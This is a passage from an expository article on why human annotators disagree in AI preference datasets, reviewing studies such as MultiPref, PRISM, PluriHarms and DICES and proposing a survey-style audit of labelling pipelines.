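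The scoring rule for the full set brings back the problem the set was designed to avoid. Each criterion a response meets contributes its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give "mention God" an average of 6, it contributes 6 × 2 = 12. If eight of them rate it 10 and the other eight −10, it contributes 0, the same as a criterion nobody cares about. Hitzig and colleagues say that any single score for a divided group encodes a particular compromise, and they suggest reporting results under different weightings or for separate subgroups. Anyone can do this, because the full set includes the ratings that cancel out in the average.

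## What individual labels show about why people disagree

Even a dataset that keeps every annotator's label doesn't show why the labels differ. If six annotators pick a secular condolence message and four pick a religious one, their values may conflict. But they may also have different tastes in prose, different guesses about what the user has lost, or different ideas of what "better" means, and some may have chosen carelessly. All of these can produce the same labels in a single round, so to tell them apart, a developer has to change something about the task and collect labels again.

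### Five sources of a split, and a test for each

| Source | Example with the two condolences | Test | Result if this is the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error or no opinion | An annotator clicks without reading, or doesn't care which reply wins | Ask the same person again some days later | Answers change from one time to the next |
| Ambiguity of the request | One annotator thinks the user lost a parent, another a job | Add the missing fact to the prompt | The split shrinks |
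| Different readings of the criterion | One takes "helpful" to mean comforting, another practical | Have everyone judge comfort and practicality separately | People agree on each |
| Taste | One likes short letters, and the secular one is shorter | Rewrite both replies to the same length and style | The split shrinks |
| Conflict of values | One wants comfort from faith, another objects to a machine assuming it | Ask the same people about other prompts that raise the same conflict | They take the same sides again |

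Repeating the question is a sensible first step, because someone who answers at random will also seem to react to every other change. Values and taste are harder to separate because both are stable. It can help to ask whether the annotator would mind if other users got the other reply. Someone who likes short letters rarely objects to strangers receiving long ones, but someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't tell a child that God took their mother probably objects to other users getting that reply.

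Annotators can also interpret the criterion differently because their values conflict. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean spiritually comforting because of their faith. All ten annotators might then agree on which reply is more comforting and which is more practical, and disagree again only when asked which quality matters more.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends several such checks, including repeating and rewording questions. People who answer consistently may still interpret the criterion differently from one another.

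### What divided the annotators of MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Few preference datasets include repeated questions, so researchers mostly have to read the pairs annotators disagreed on and infer the cause. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this with the individual labels they released for two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each labeled by four annotators from a pool of 189. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each labeled by three to five annotators from a pool of roughly 1,000. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, so the researchers treated the difference between the two scores as a preference.

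A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 pairs included some that Nvidia had left out of its original release because of high disagreement. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides for 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

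The researchers developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs per dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well, with a kappa of just under 0.6. A pair could have several causes, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
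| Format | Different layouts for a comparison of two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": describe the server or act as one | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | A recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to challenge a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
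| Complexity | How technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | Whether to list ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Comply or refuse | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | A garbled sum | 4% | 4% |

Length and format each came up more often than safety in both datasets. But in about 25% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, one or both responses were refusals, compared with 4% in HelpSteer2. The prompts probably explain much of this difference, since some of MultiPref's came from Anthropic's dataset on harmlessness.

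Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error. Xu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of disagreements, but the study's taxonomy doesn't quite support that. Its "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses, which some annotators missed or took less seriously than others did. The taxonomy has no category for annotators who clicked at random or had no opinion, and nobody can identify them by reading the two responses. When one response has 356 words and the other has 53, for example, length is an obvious explanation for a disagreement, whether or not any annotator cared about it.

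### Why few value conflicts turned up

The percentages in the table cover only disagreements that annotators had a chance to express, after the choice of prompts and candidate responses had already removed many others. Almost any two responses can differ in length, but very few pairs set a religious reply against a secular one. The table therefore doesn't show that people seldom disagree about values.

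In the earlier worked example, where religion comes up as often as in PRISM's unguided conversations, 10,000 comparisons include only about ten religious-versus-secular pairs, and four annotators would split on about nine of them. MultiPref has roughly 3,900 diverging pairs, so a random sample of 100 diverging pairs would include any of those nine only about a fifth of the time. A deep division affecting everyone in the population could therefore be missing from the taxonomy.

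The table is better evidence of what the ordinary preference data that developers collect contains. Much of the disagreement in it is about length or format, which users could choose for themselves in a setting.

### How reward models and AI judges treat split pairs

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored split pairs about as decisively as agreed ones, although a model could give nearly equal scores to two responses that divide people. For the HelpSteer2 model described earlier, the average gap between the two scores was 1.57 points for agreed pairs, 1.22 for all diverging pairs, and 0.86 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. Training on every label separately shrank the gaps but didn't help the models distinguish split pairs from agreed ones.

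The researchers also tested whether a small score gap could identify pairs with strong preferences on both sides. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen such pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen other pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so a small gap was, if anything, a sign of less division.

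Their alternative is a version of distributional preference learning that predicts a mean and a spread for each response's score. The model then converts the distribution of the difference between two scores into expected labels: a tie if the difference is under 0.5, a slight preference from 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference above that. Suppose two condolences have equal mean scores. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the scores vary independently, the model predicts that about 92% of annotators will call a tie. With standard deviations of 1, it predicts that 28% will call a tie and 14% will significantly prefer each one. An ordinary reward model would give the two condolences equal scores in both cases.

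This version reached an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 without becoming less accurate at predicting which response people preferred. Another version, which predicts the whole distribution of 1-to-5 ratings, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These scores are better than guessing but too low to rely on for any one pair. Either version could help a developer decide which pairs to send to more annotators.

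AI judges are no more cautious than reward models when people disagree. With a widely used judging prompt, a language model picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed. When annotators split over whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from tests of general ability so that they don't penalise a model for a defensible policy on refusals. That is reasonable for tests, but a developer who applied the same filter to preference data would remove the disagreements along with the unfair penalties.

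### Answers from people without opinions

A more basic objection is that many labels don't express a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues make the strongest case for this, starting from the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 study of public opinion. Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that many people seemed to be answering at random. He used the term "non-attitudes" for cases like this, where people give answers without holding opinions. Later research found that people do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that answers shift dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know".

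When people construct a preference, they weigh real considerations but form the judgement on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they respond differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality", although the two mean the same thing. Someone with mixed feelings about religion might choose the religious condolence if the user mentions a church funeral and the secular one if the user mentions a hospital. That choice partly reflects what matters to the person, but they may choose differently on another prompt.

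Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two datasets. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person rated the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as signs of confusion or inattention, and one as a real but unsettled view.

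In the other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). A language model had written 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, from benign to clearly harmful, and an algorithm selected the 150 from these, mostly from the middle of the range. Participants rated requests rather than choosing between responses, but their ratings bear on disputes about when a model should refuse.

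Nobody rated the same PluriHarms prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings and judged three pairs to be equivalent. On those pairs, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

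When the PluriHarms annotators were split by a measure of inconsistency, the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If this is right, a developer who counts every label equally may be training on noise that systematically lowers harm ratings.

### How far the suspicion should go

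Ratings of the greeting reveal little about people's values, so they can't show that ratings on contested questions are unreliable. Of the 44 repeated cases, 18 were generic exchanges such as greetings and thanks, and only four involved contested values. The researchers classified none of those four as non-attitudes, but this result follows partly from their coding criteria, one of which was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They also examined only inconsistent cases, so the 57% that they called non-attitudes is a share of inconsistencies, not of all ratings. PRISM's participants often scored several replies side by side, so the same greeting may have seemed better or worse depending on the replies shown with it.

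The measured rate of inconsistency depends heavily on which pairs count as similar. In the main analysis of PRISM, 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%) had score gaps of at least 15 points. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) did. The larger pool may include different replies to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently. PRISM's 8,011 opening prompts, with four replies each, would produce about 48,000 such pairs.

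In PluriHarms, the researchers had to lower the similarity threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 and still found only seven pairs. One researcher decided which were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might judge them differently. The share of gaps above 30 points was 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two about finding security flaws in an app, and 24% for the reactor requests. People as a group rated the first reactor request 15 points higher than the second, so many may have seen a real difference. "Rapidly increase reactivity" sounds like sabotage, whereas "maximize reactor power output" could come from a reckless engineer.

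The filter's more serious problem is that it measures inconsistency without using repeated questions. It takes a person's ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as child harm, and divides their variance by the variance expected in random groups of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 supposedly suggests weak or absent preferences.

Suppose one annotator rates five prompts on a theme, from mild to severe, at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Another finds the whole theme alarming and rates them 85, 90, 90, 95 and 95. The variances are 800 and 14. If random groups of ratings have a variance of 800 for both people, their ratios are 1.0 and 0.02. By this measure, the first annotator's careful distinctions look random and the second annotator's blanket disapproval looks like a well-formed preference. This mistake is easy to make with PluriHarms because Li and colleagues chose its prompts to range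 from benign to harmful.

This could help explain why "consistent" annotators were also stricter. People disagree about how strict to be with borderline requests, so the filter may remove one side of a real disagreement. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter doesn't obviously target a recognisable group, but it can still favour an outlook found in every group.

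The 18.6% figure is also hard to interpret. In the detailed analysis, which repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt, keeping only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, or 11% of the full 150. Keeping only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. Keeping a random half would also sometimes change the verdict on borderline prompts, but the researchers don't report how often.

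Another result from PluriHarms suggests that much of the variation between people is systematic. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points on the 100-point scale, compared with about 25 when it got the group's average ratings instead. A person's own ratings would not improve the predictions like this if differences between people were random. Some of the improvement may come from people who use higher or lower numbers for everything, so the result doesn't prove that people have distinct values.

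Real repeats would be a better basis for a filter, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items. Even then, a developer should be careful about whom to remove. Suppose 30% of people firmly want the secular condolence, 30% firmly want the religious one, and 40% lean toward the secular one and pick it three times out of four. The secular condolence wins 60% of the labels, but only 50% if the developer discards everyone who wavers. The people in the middle did have a preference, though a weak one, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such preferences can be defensible.

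Xu and colleagues have the opposite concern. They argue that variation in people's labels reflects the plurality of human values and should be preserved as an end in itself, though they exclude clear errors such as misread instructions. The two positions conflict more over what to assume about the data than over what data to collect. Releasing individual labels with annotator IDs and some repeated questions would let others test both assumptions, whereas filtering the labels before release leaves them with only one.

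### What a hundred raters per conversation reveal

Three or four labels per item are too few to show whether a disagreement follows group lines. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides enough labels to check this for chatbot safety. In one part, 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and 104 raters remained after quality checks. The other part has 990 conversations, each judged by 60 to 70 raters from India and the United States. If 60% of a population considers a reply safe, an estimate of that share from five raters has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with about 5 points from 104 raters.

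In one conversation from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence in the United States explains the difference.

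The same figures show how much people disagreed within each group. If each answer counts as either "unsafe" or something else, two random white raters would disagree 46% of the time, two random Black raters 42%, and one white and one Black rater 56%. So the racial difference is large, but a developer who hired one person to represent each group would still miss most of the disagreement.

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) turn this comparison into an index by dividing the agreement within a group by the agreement between its members and everyone else. A value above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders. To check whether a high value could be due to chance, they shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times, leaving each rater's answers intact, and count how often the random groups score as high. The test can show that a disagreement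 is systematic, but not that it concerns values.

Which group appears to agree most also depends on how agreement is measured. In DICES, Latino raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did by Krippendorff's alpha, but white raters agreed most by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. Broad categories can also hide differences. Homan and colleagues found strong effects for combinations of race and gender across both parts of the dataset, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. However, some groups were very small, including one of only ten Indigenous raters.

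PluriHarms likewise suggests that group labels capture little of why people differ. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Traits could not have explained most of the variation, because most of it was between prompts. But a developer who records only annotators' age, race and gender will miss much of why they disagree.

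DICES also shows how people can disagree about the criterion. Safety experts, who write rater guidelines and oversee evaluations, disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the 350 conversations. In 30% of the conversations, the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in the other 4% it was the reverse. The experts may have had stricter values, noticed risks that others missed, or applied a professional definition of "unsafe". Adding more crowd raters would make the estimate of this gap more precise but wouldn't explain it.

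Aroyo and colleagues say that separating sincere differences of belief from error needs more research. They removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues, who describe the screening for the whole collection, also list disagreeing unusually often with other raters as a warning sign. They inspected each flagged rater's answers by hand before removing anyone, which helps protect careful raters who often disagree with others.

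## Auditing a pipeline with the methods of survey research

Researchers can use individual labels to study only the disagreements that annotators had a chance to express. If no annotator compared a religious condolence with a secular one, the dataset cannot show whether the population is divided over such replies.

An auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the dataset. It can come from an independent standard, such as a survey of how people divide on a question, or from an experiment in which the auditor feeds a known disagreement into the pipeline, or changes one stage, and compares the results. Survey researchers have used both methods for decades, because they can't tell from a poll's answers what the people it didn't reach would have said.

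### Total survey error, and where it stops fitting

Survey researchers use the term total survey error for the ways a poll can go wrong. In *Total survey error*, Groves and Lyberg (2010) call it the central organising structure of their field. Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* divides the errors into problems of representation (who answers) and problems of measurement (what researchers can learn from their answers). Bad sampling or bad questions will give bad estimates, even if the other is perfect.

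Each error also has a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance. If believers are 45% of the population but 30% of a vendor's workers, the bias is 15 percentage points. A sample of 100 of those workers adds a random error of about five points. Hiring more workers from the same vendor shrinks the random error but not the bias.

| Type of error | In a survey | In a preference pipeline |
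|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The list of phone numbers omits people without phones | The vendor has no workers from a religious minority, or no prompt in the pool raises the conflict |
| Sampling | A random thousand people happen to include few farmers | Three annotators all happen to be secular, or a random pair happens to contain two secular replies |
| Nonresponse | People who refuse to take part differ from those who agree | Annotators skip upsetting prompts or leave the project |
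| Measurement | The answer list omits what many people think | All the replies take one side, or the instructions prescribe one |
| Processing | A clerk codes an answer wrongly | A filter deletes split labels, or a majority vote overrides them |

The scheme fits annotators better than it fits prompts, because a pollster writes the questions and samples only people, whereas a preference pipeline samples both people and prompts. A pollster can define the adult population of France and try to list it, but nobody can list all the requests that people might send a chatbot, so there is no obvious correct value to compare "5% of prompts" with. It is also unclear which population the people should represent. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, leave open whether it should be everyone who uses a model or everyone it affects.

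Total survey error also presupposes a true value. Tom W. Smith (2011), a survey researcher at the University of Chicago, points out that, strictly defined, the term covers only differences between true and measured values, although people use it more loosely. A single label on a condolence has no true value in that sense. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) deals with this by letting the "true" label differ between annotators. For an audit, a simpler solution is to treat the population's split on a pair of replies as the true value, since a good survey can estimate it.

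Pollsters usually add errors together (the average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance). But losses in a preference pipeline multiply, so an error budget that looks acceptable in total could include a stage that removes every religious reply.

Puts and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, propose a version of the framework for machine learning and acknowledge that adapting the original is difficult. Even most surveys don't try to estimate every component of error, according to Groves and Lyberg, because doing so places too great a burden on the design. They think the framework's lasting value is in planning, when a researcher can still choose to accept more of one error to reduce another.

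### Small changes to the form

Survey researchers often measure these errors with a split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of a sample get different versions of a question. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser collected many such experiments in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In one, researchers asked Americans what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. About 62% of those who chose from a list of five answers picked "to think for themselves", while about 5% of those who answered in their own words said anything like it.

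Candidate responses work like that list. If no reply mentions God, few annotators will ask for one that does in a comment box, even if many would have picked it. The comment box is still worth having, but an auditor can't take a lack of such requests as evidence that nobody wanted a religious reply.

Schuman and Presser also asked about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, a bill so obscure that hardly anyone could have had a view on it. About 30% of people gave an opinion when the question did not offer "don't know", compared with about 10% when it did. Researchers still disagree about whether to offer that option. Some think it lets people avoid thinking, while others think having no opinion is a valid answer.

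Eckman, Plank and Kreuter argue that labelling is enough like answering a web survey for such findings to carry over, and some of them do. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 Americans to five versions of a form that differed only in layout. Every version used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions, and asked whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language.

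| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

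The one-screen form produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Survey researchers would expect this, because people who can tick several boxes at once tend to stop after the first reasonable one. Kern and colleagues suspect that this form is also the most common, since it takes the fewest clicks. In the last two rows, each question got fewer positive answers when it came second, which may be due to fatigue.

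The layout changed some shares by about seven points. A shift of that size would turn a 55/45 split between two condolences into 48/52, changing which one wins. The effect may differ in size when annotators compare two replies instead of flagging tweets, but a developer can measure it with little extra work by randomly assigning annotators to different layouts.

The effect on trained models was smaller. Models trained on the one-screen labels were worst at predicting offensive language, with a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 79% to 80% for the others. Models did no better when they were trained and tested on labels from the same layout.

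The finding on "don't know" did not carry over. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers in which half the annotators could answer "don't know". Fewer than 3% chose it, and the distribution of labels hardly changed. This makes sense because an annotator has the tweet and a definition to work from, whereas the people asked about the trade bill had no information to base an answer on. Preference comparisons probably fall between the two, since Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators answered "neither" 20% of the time.

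### Which preferences a dataset can measure

Survey methods help an auditor who already has a question in mind, but Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start without one in *What's in My Human Feedback?* They distinguish between measurable preferences, which are the ways the two responses in a pair differ, and expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict which response people chose.

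Their method first turns each response into an embedding, or list of numbers, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. The result captures how the two responses differ, but people can't interpret the numbers, so a sparse autoencoder converts them into readable features. This small neural network is trained to rebuild its input from a few features at a time, which pushes each feature toward a recognisable meaning. Movva and colleagues gave it 32 features per dataset and let it use about four for each pair. A feature for religious language would be positive if the first response has more of it, negative if the second does, and zero if they don't differ. In a dataset where the responses never differ on religion, training wouldn't favour such a feature because it wouldn't help rebuild the input.

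Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what sets the responses apart, for example "uses emojis". A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if the second model's answers correlate significantly with the feature. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed this test.

These two steps don't use the labels, so a developer can run them before paying any annotators. The last step uses the labels in a regression that estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a response's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length.

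The researchers applied this method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. PRISM and Community Alignment are the most useful comparison because their annotators got the same instruction to talk about something that mattered to them. PRISM's responses, drawn independently from 21 models, differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged at all. In Community Alignment, one model wrote several responses together, and these differed more in content, such as whether they raised social justice or recommended luxury over budget options. As a result, although PRISM has well over a hundred prompts about abortion, its labels are much more informative about whether people want an answer than about which answer they want. Milli also worked on Community Alignment, so this isn't a fully independent check on that dataset's design, but the method is public,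 so anyone can repeat it.

The expressed preferences also varied from one dataset to another.

| Dataset | If a response does this | Change in its win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points |
| LM Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| PRISM | Won't express an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
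| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit comments | Uses slang or informal language | +7 points |

The apparent conflict of values over refusals in the first two rows may come from a difference in the tasks the two groups did. Anthropic told some of HH's annotators to pick the more harmful of two replies and then counted the other one as preferred. LM Arena's visitors brought their own requests and presumably wanted them fulfilled.

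The row on sustainability shows how easily an expressed preference can be mistaken for a value. Hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain why annotators rejected responses that raised sustainability, since three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, so people were probably rejecting an irrelevant lecture. A reward model could still learn to give lower scores to responses that discuss sustainability where it is relevant.

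An average can also hide a minority. Community Alignment has enough labels per person to estimate each annotator's own preferences, and the most divisive difference by far was between paragraphs and bulleted lists. Most people preferred lists, but about 18% preferred paragraphs. On average, annotators also disliked cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details. If preferences follow a bell curve, the published average and spread imply that around 11% preferred the reflections. This preference varied significantly with people's politics and education, but it doesn't measure religious outlook alone, because the spiritual responses were also less practical.

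On average, the features achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, and annotators' written reasons matched an active feature 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random features. But the features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement on LM Arena and only 30% on HH.

For an auditor, the method's main weakness is that it tends to miss rare differences. With 32 features and about four active per pair, the average feature is active in one pair out of eight. A difference that occurs in ten pairs out of 10,000, as religion did in the earlier example, has almost no chance of getting its own feature. Using more features helps, but a larger share of them are repeats. For Community Alignment, 128 features included 72 distinct ones, compared with 24 of the original 32. The researchers also removed all non-English text, so any conflict that people raise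 only in Hindi or Portuguese is missing. Finally, the method can only describe differences that are present in the data. An auditor has to know already that people disagree about religion to recognize its absence from a list of features as a gap.

Developers can also use the method to remove a disagreement. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 LM Arena pairs in which people had chosen a harmful answer over a refusal. A reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46% (random guessing gives 25%), with no measurable loss elsewhere. This is a sensible way to make a model safer, but the reversed labels no longer record what people chose, so developers who do this should keep the originals.

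### A proposed audit

The following procedure is a proposal that combines these methods, not an established practice.

1. **List conflicts from an outside survey.** The auditor takes questions about how people ought to act, on which each side has at least 20% of the population, and leaves out questions about facts.
2. **Measure the split on real replies.** A survey answer doesn't settle how people would judge two full responses. The auditor therefore writes pairs of replies, as equal as possible in length and quality, and shows them to a random sample of the population.
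3. **Plant the conflict.** Some planted items are prompts, which enter the pipeline like any others and test every later stage. Others are finished pairs, which test only the annotators, the instructions and the aggregation.
4. **Count the survivors.** After each stage, the auditor records how many planted items remain and whether the two sides are still present.
5. **Change one stage at a time.** Random halves of the planted items go through different versions of a stage, with everything else the same.
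6. **Repeat some items.** The same annotators see them again some days later, which gives an estimate of noise.
7. **Publish what was dropped.** The release includes the removed items, or at least a count for each rule that removed them.

Planted prompts can't test how prompts enter the pool, because the auditor puts them there. To test that stage, the auditor has to count how often ordinary prompts raise each conflict and compare the count with a published target.

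Researchers have changed one stage at random before. Kern and colleagues did so with the form. *SurveyMan* (2014), a programming language for surveys, randomises the order and wording of questions for each person and reports any question whose results depend on order or wording. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend separate sessions for the repeats.

Vendors already mix in comparisons with a known correct answer to catch careless workers. Planted conflicts need different treatment because they have no correct answer, and a vendor that scored them as if they did would penalise everyone who chose the other answer. The wording of the planted prompts also has to vary, or a duplicate filter will remove them and annotators will recognise them.

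### One planted conflict, split 55 to 45

An audit might use a set of prompts from grieving users, each with a secular and a religious reply. In a random sample of 1,000 people, 55% could choose the secular reply on average and 45% the religious one. If each person judges one pair, the margin of error is about three percentage points.

The auditor plants 400 of these prompts. At the rate that Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured for traditional values, ordinary sampling would produce a religious reply in about 60 of the 400 sets of four. If the pipeline then picked two replies from each set at random, annotators would see the religious one in about 30 pairs, which would yield about 90 labels with three annotators per pair. A simple count would therefore show that the pipeline lost about 370 of the 400 planted conflicts before anyone judged them, most of them because the model wrote only secular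 replies.

To compare two ways of generating replies, an auditor can draw replies independently for half of the prompts and have the model write four replies together for the other half. About 20 prompts in each half are enough to distinguish a rate of 15% from a rate of 60%.

It takes more data to check whether the labels still show the 55/45 split. Let p₀ be the minority's share in the population, here 0.45, and p₁ its share among the labels that the pipeline produces. The standard formula for the number of labels is

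n = (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The two constants give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real loss. If the religious share has fallen to 35%, n is (0.975 + 0.401)² / 0.01, or about 190.

| Religious share among the labels | Labels needed to detect the loss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6 |
| 20% | 28 |
| 25% | 45 |
| 30% | 83 |
| 35% | 190 |
| 40% | 770 |

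The first row uses a direct calculation. If the split were intact, six labels in a row would favour the secular reply only 2.8% of the time (0.55⁶). A few labels can therefore show that a conflict has vanished, but detecting a drop of five points takes hundreds. The 90 labels from the planted prompts could reveal a fall to 30% but would not reliably reveal a fall to 35%. The auditor would have to plant about 850 prompts to get 190 labels this way, but could get 192 by planting 64 finished pairs at the labelling stage.

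The labels have to come from different people. Someone who firmly wants a religious reply will choose it on every pair, so four labels from that person are no better than one for estimating how many people share the preference. A team of 40 contractors, like the one that labeled data for InstructGPT, can supply at most 40 independent answers about whether people want religious replies, however many labels it produces.

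Suppose 67 of the 192 labels (35%) favour the religious reply. The auditor now knows that one side was weakened somewhere between the population and the labels, but doesn't know why. The vendor may employ few believers, or the instructions may discourage religious replies. To find out, the auditor randomly splits the annotators into two halves, gives one half the usual instructions, and asks the other half which reply they would want themselves. If the religious share returns to 45% in the second half, the instructions were responsible. This comparison needs about 376 labels from each half, because both shares are now estimates.

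If the share stays at 35%, the pool of annotators is more likely to be the cause. The developer can then recruit more believers or give the existing ones more weight. In a keynote talk, Eckman (2025) presented PAIR, a method that adjusts labels to match a population, and listed which population to match as an open question. Weighting would correct the 35% only if the believers in the pool choose like those outside it, and it can't add the preferences of a group that the pool doesn't include.

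The auditor can use the repeated items to estimate how much of the split is noise. At 55/45, two random people disagree 49.5% of the time. If annotators who see the same pair twice change their answer 20% of the time, the remaining 29.5 points, or about 60% of the disagreement, are persistent. The auditor has to repeat items in the benchmark survey too. If people there change their own answers as often as they disagree with each other, the 55/45 split doesn't reflect a persistent disagreement that the pipeline could have lost.

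The last check does not depend on sample size. If the 45% minority were still fully represented, about three quarters of the finished pairs would show a split with three labels per pair. A majority vote removes every split, and Nvidia's filter would delete the pairs that contain one. The audit report should give both the number of splits that annotators produced and the number that remain in the release.

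### What an audit costs

Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, so one comparison of instructions would cost at least $750. Testing twenty conflicts would cost about $15,000, or 3% of the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a smaller data contract. The benchmark survey costs more per answer, because a random sample of the population is harder to recruit than a vendor's regular workers. But each person can judge many pairs (the YouGov survey used 20 prompts per person), so one survey can cover all twenty conflicts.

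If an auditor tests twenty conflicts, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, even a perfect pipeline will produce one false alarm on average. Any conflict that fails therefore needs a second test with new items.

A developer who won't pay for any of this can still use a language model, before hiring anyone, to count how many candidate sets include both sides of each conflict. This count covers the stage with the largest measured loss.

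Disclosure may be harder to get than money. Members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research's Transparency Initiative, which began in 2014, agree to publish their question wording, recruitment and weighting. This shows that companies in a competitive business can disclose their methods. According to Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, these polling firms have been more accurate than others, though that may be because careful firms are more willing to join, rather than because openness improves polls.

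### Privacy of individual labels

The audit works best when outsiders can see individual labels linked by an annotator ID, but the same link exposes annotators. Someone who labels a few dozen replies about God, abortion and immigration has in effect filled in a questionnaire on their religious and political views, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive.

Removing names isn't enough to keep annotators anonymous. Suppose a release lists each annotator's country (five options), age band (six), education (four), gender (three) and political position (five), which makes 1,800 possible combinations. With 3,603 annotators, as in Community Alignment, each combination fits two people on average, and many fit exactly one. An employer or relative who knows that someone did this work could find that person's row. Written explanations are riskier, because people mention their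 church or town.

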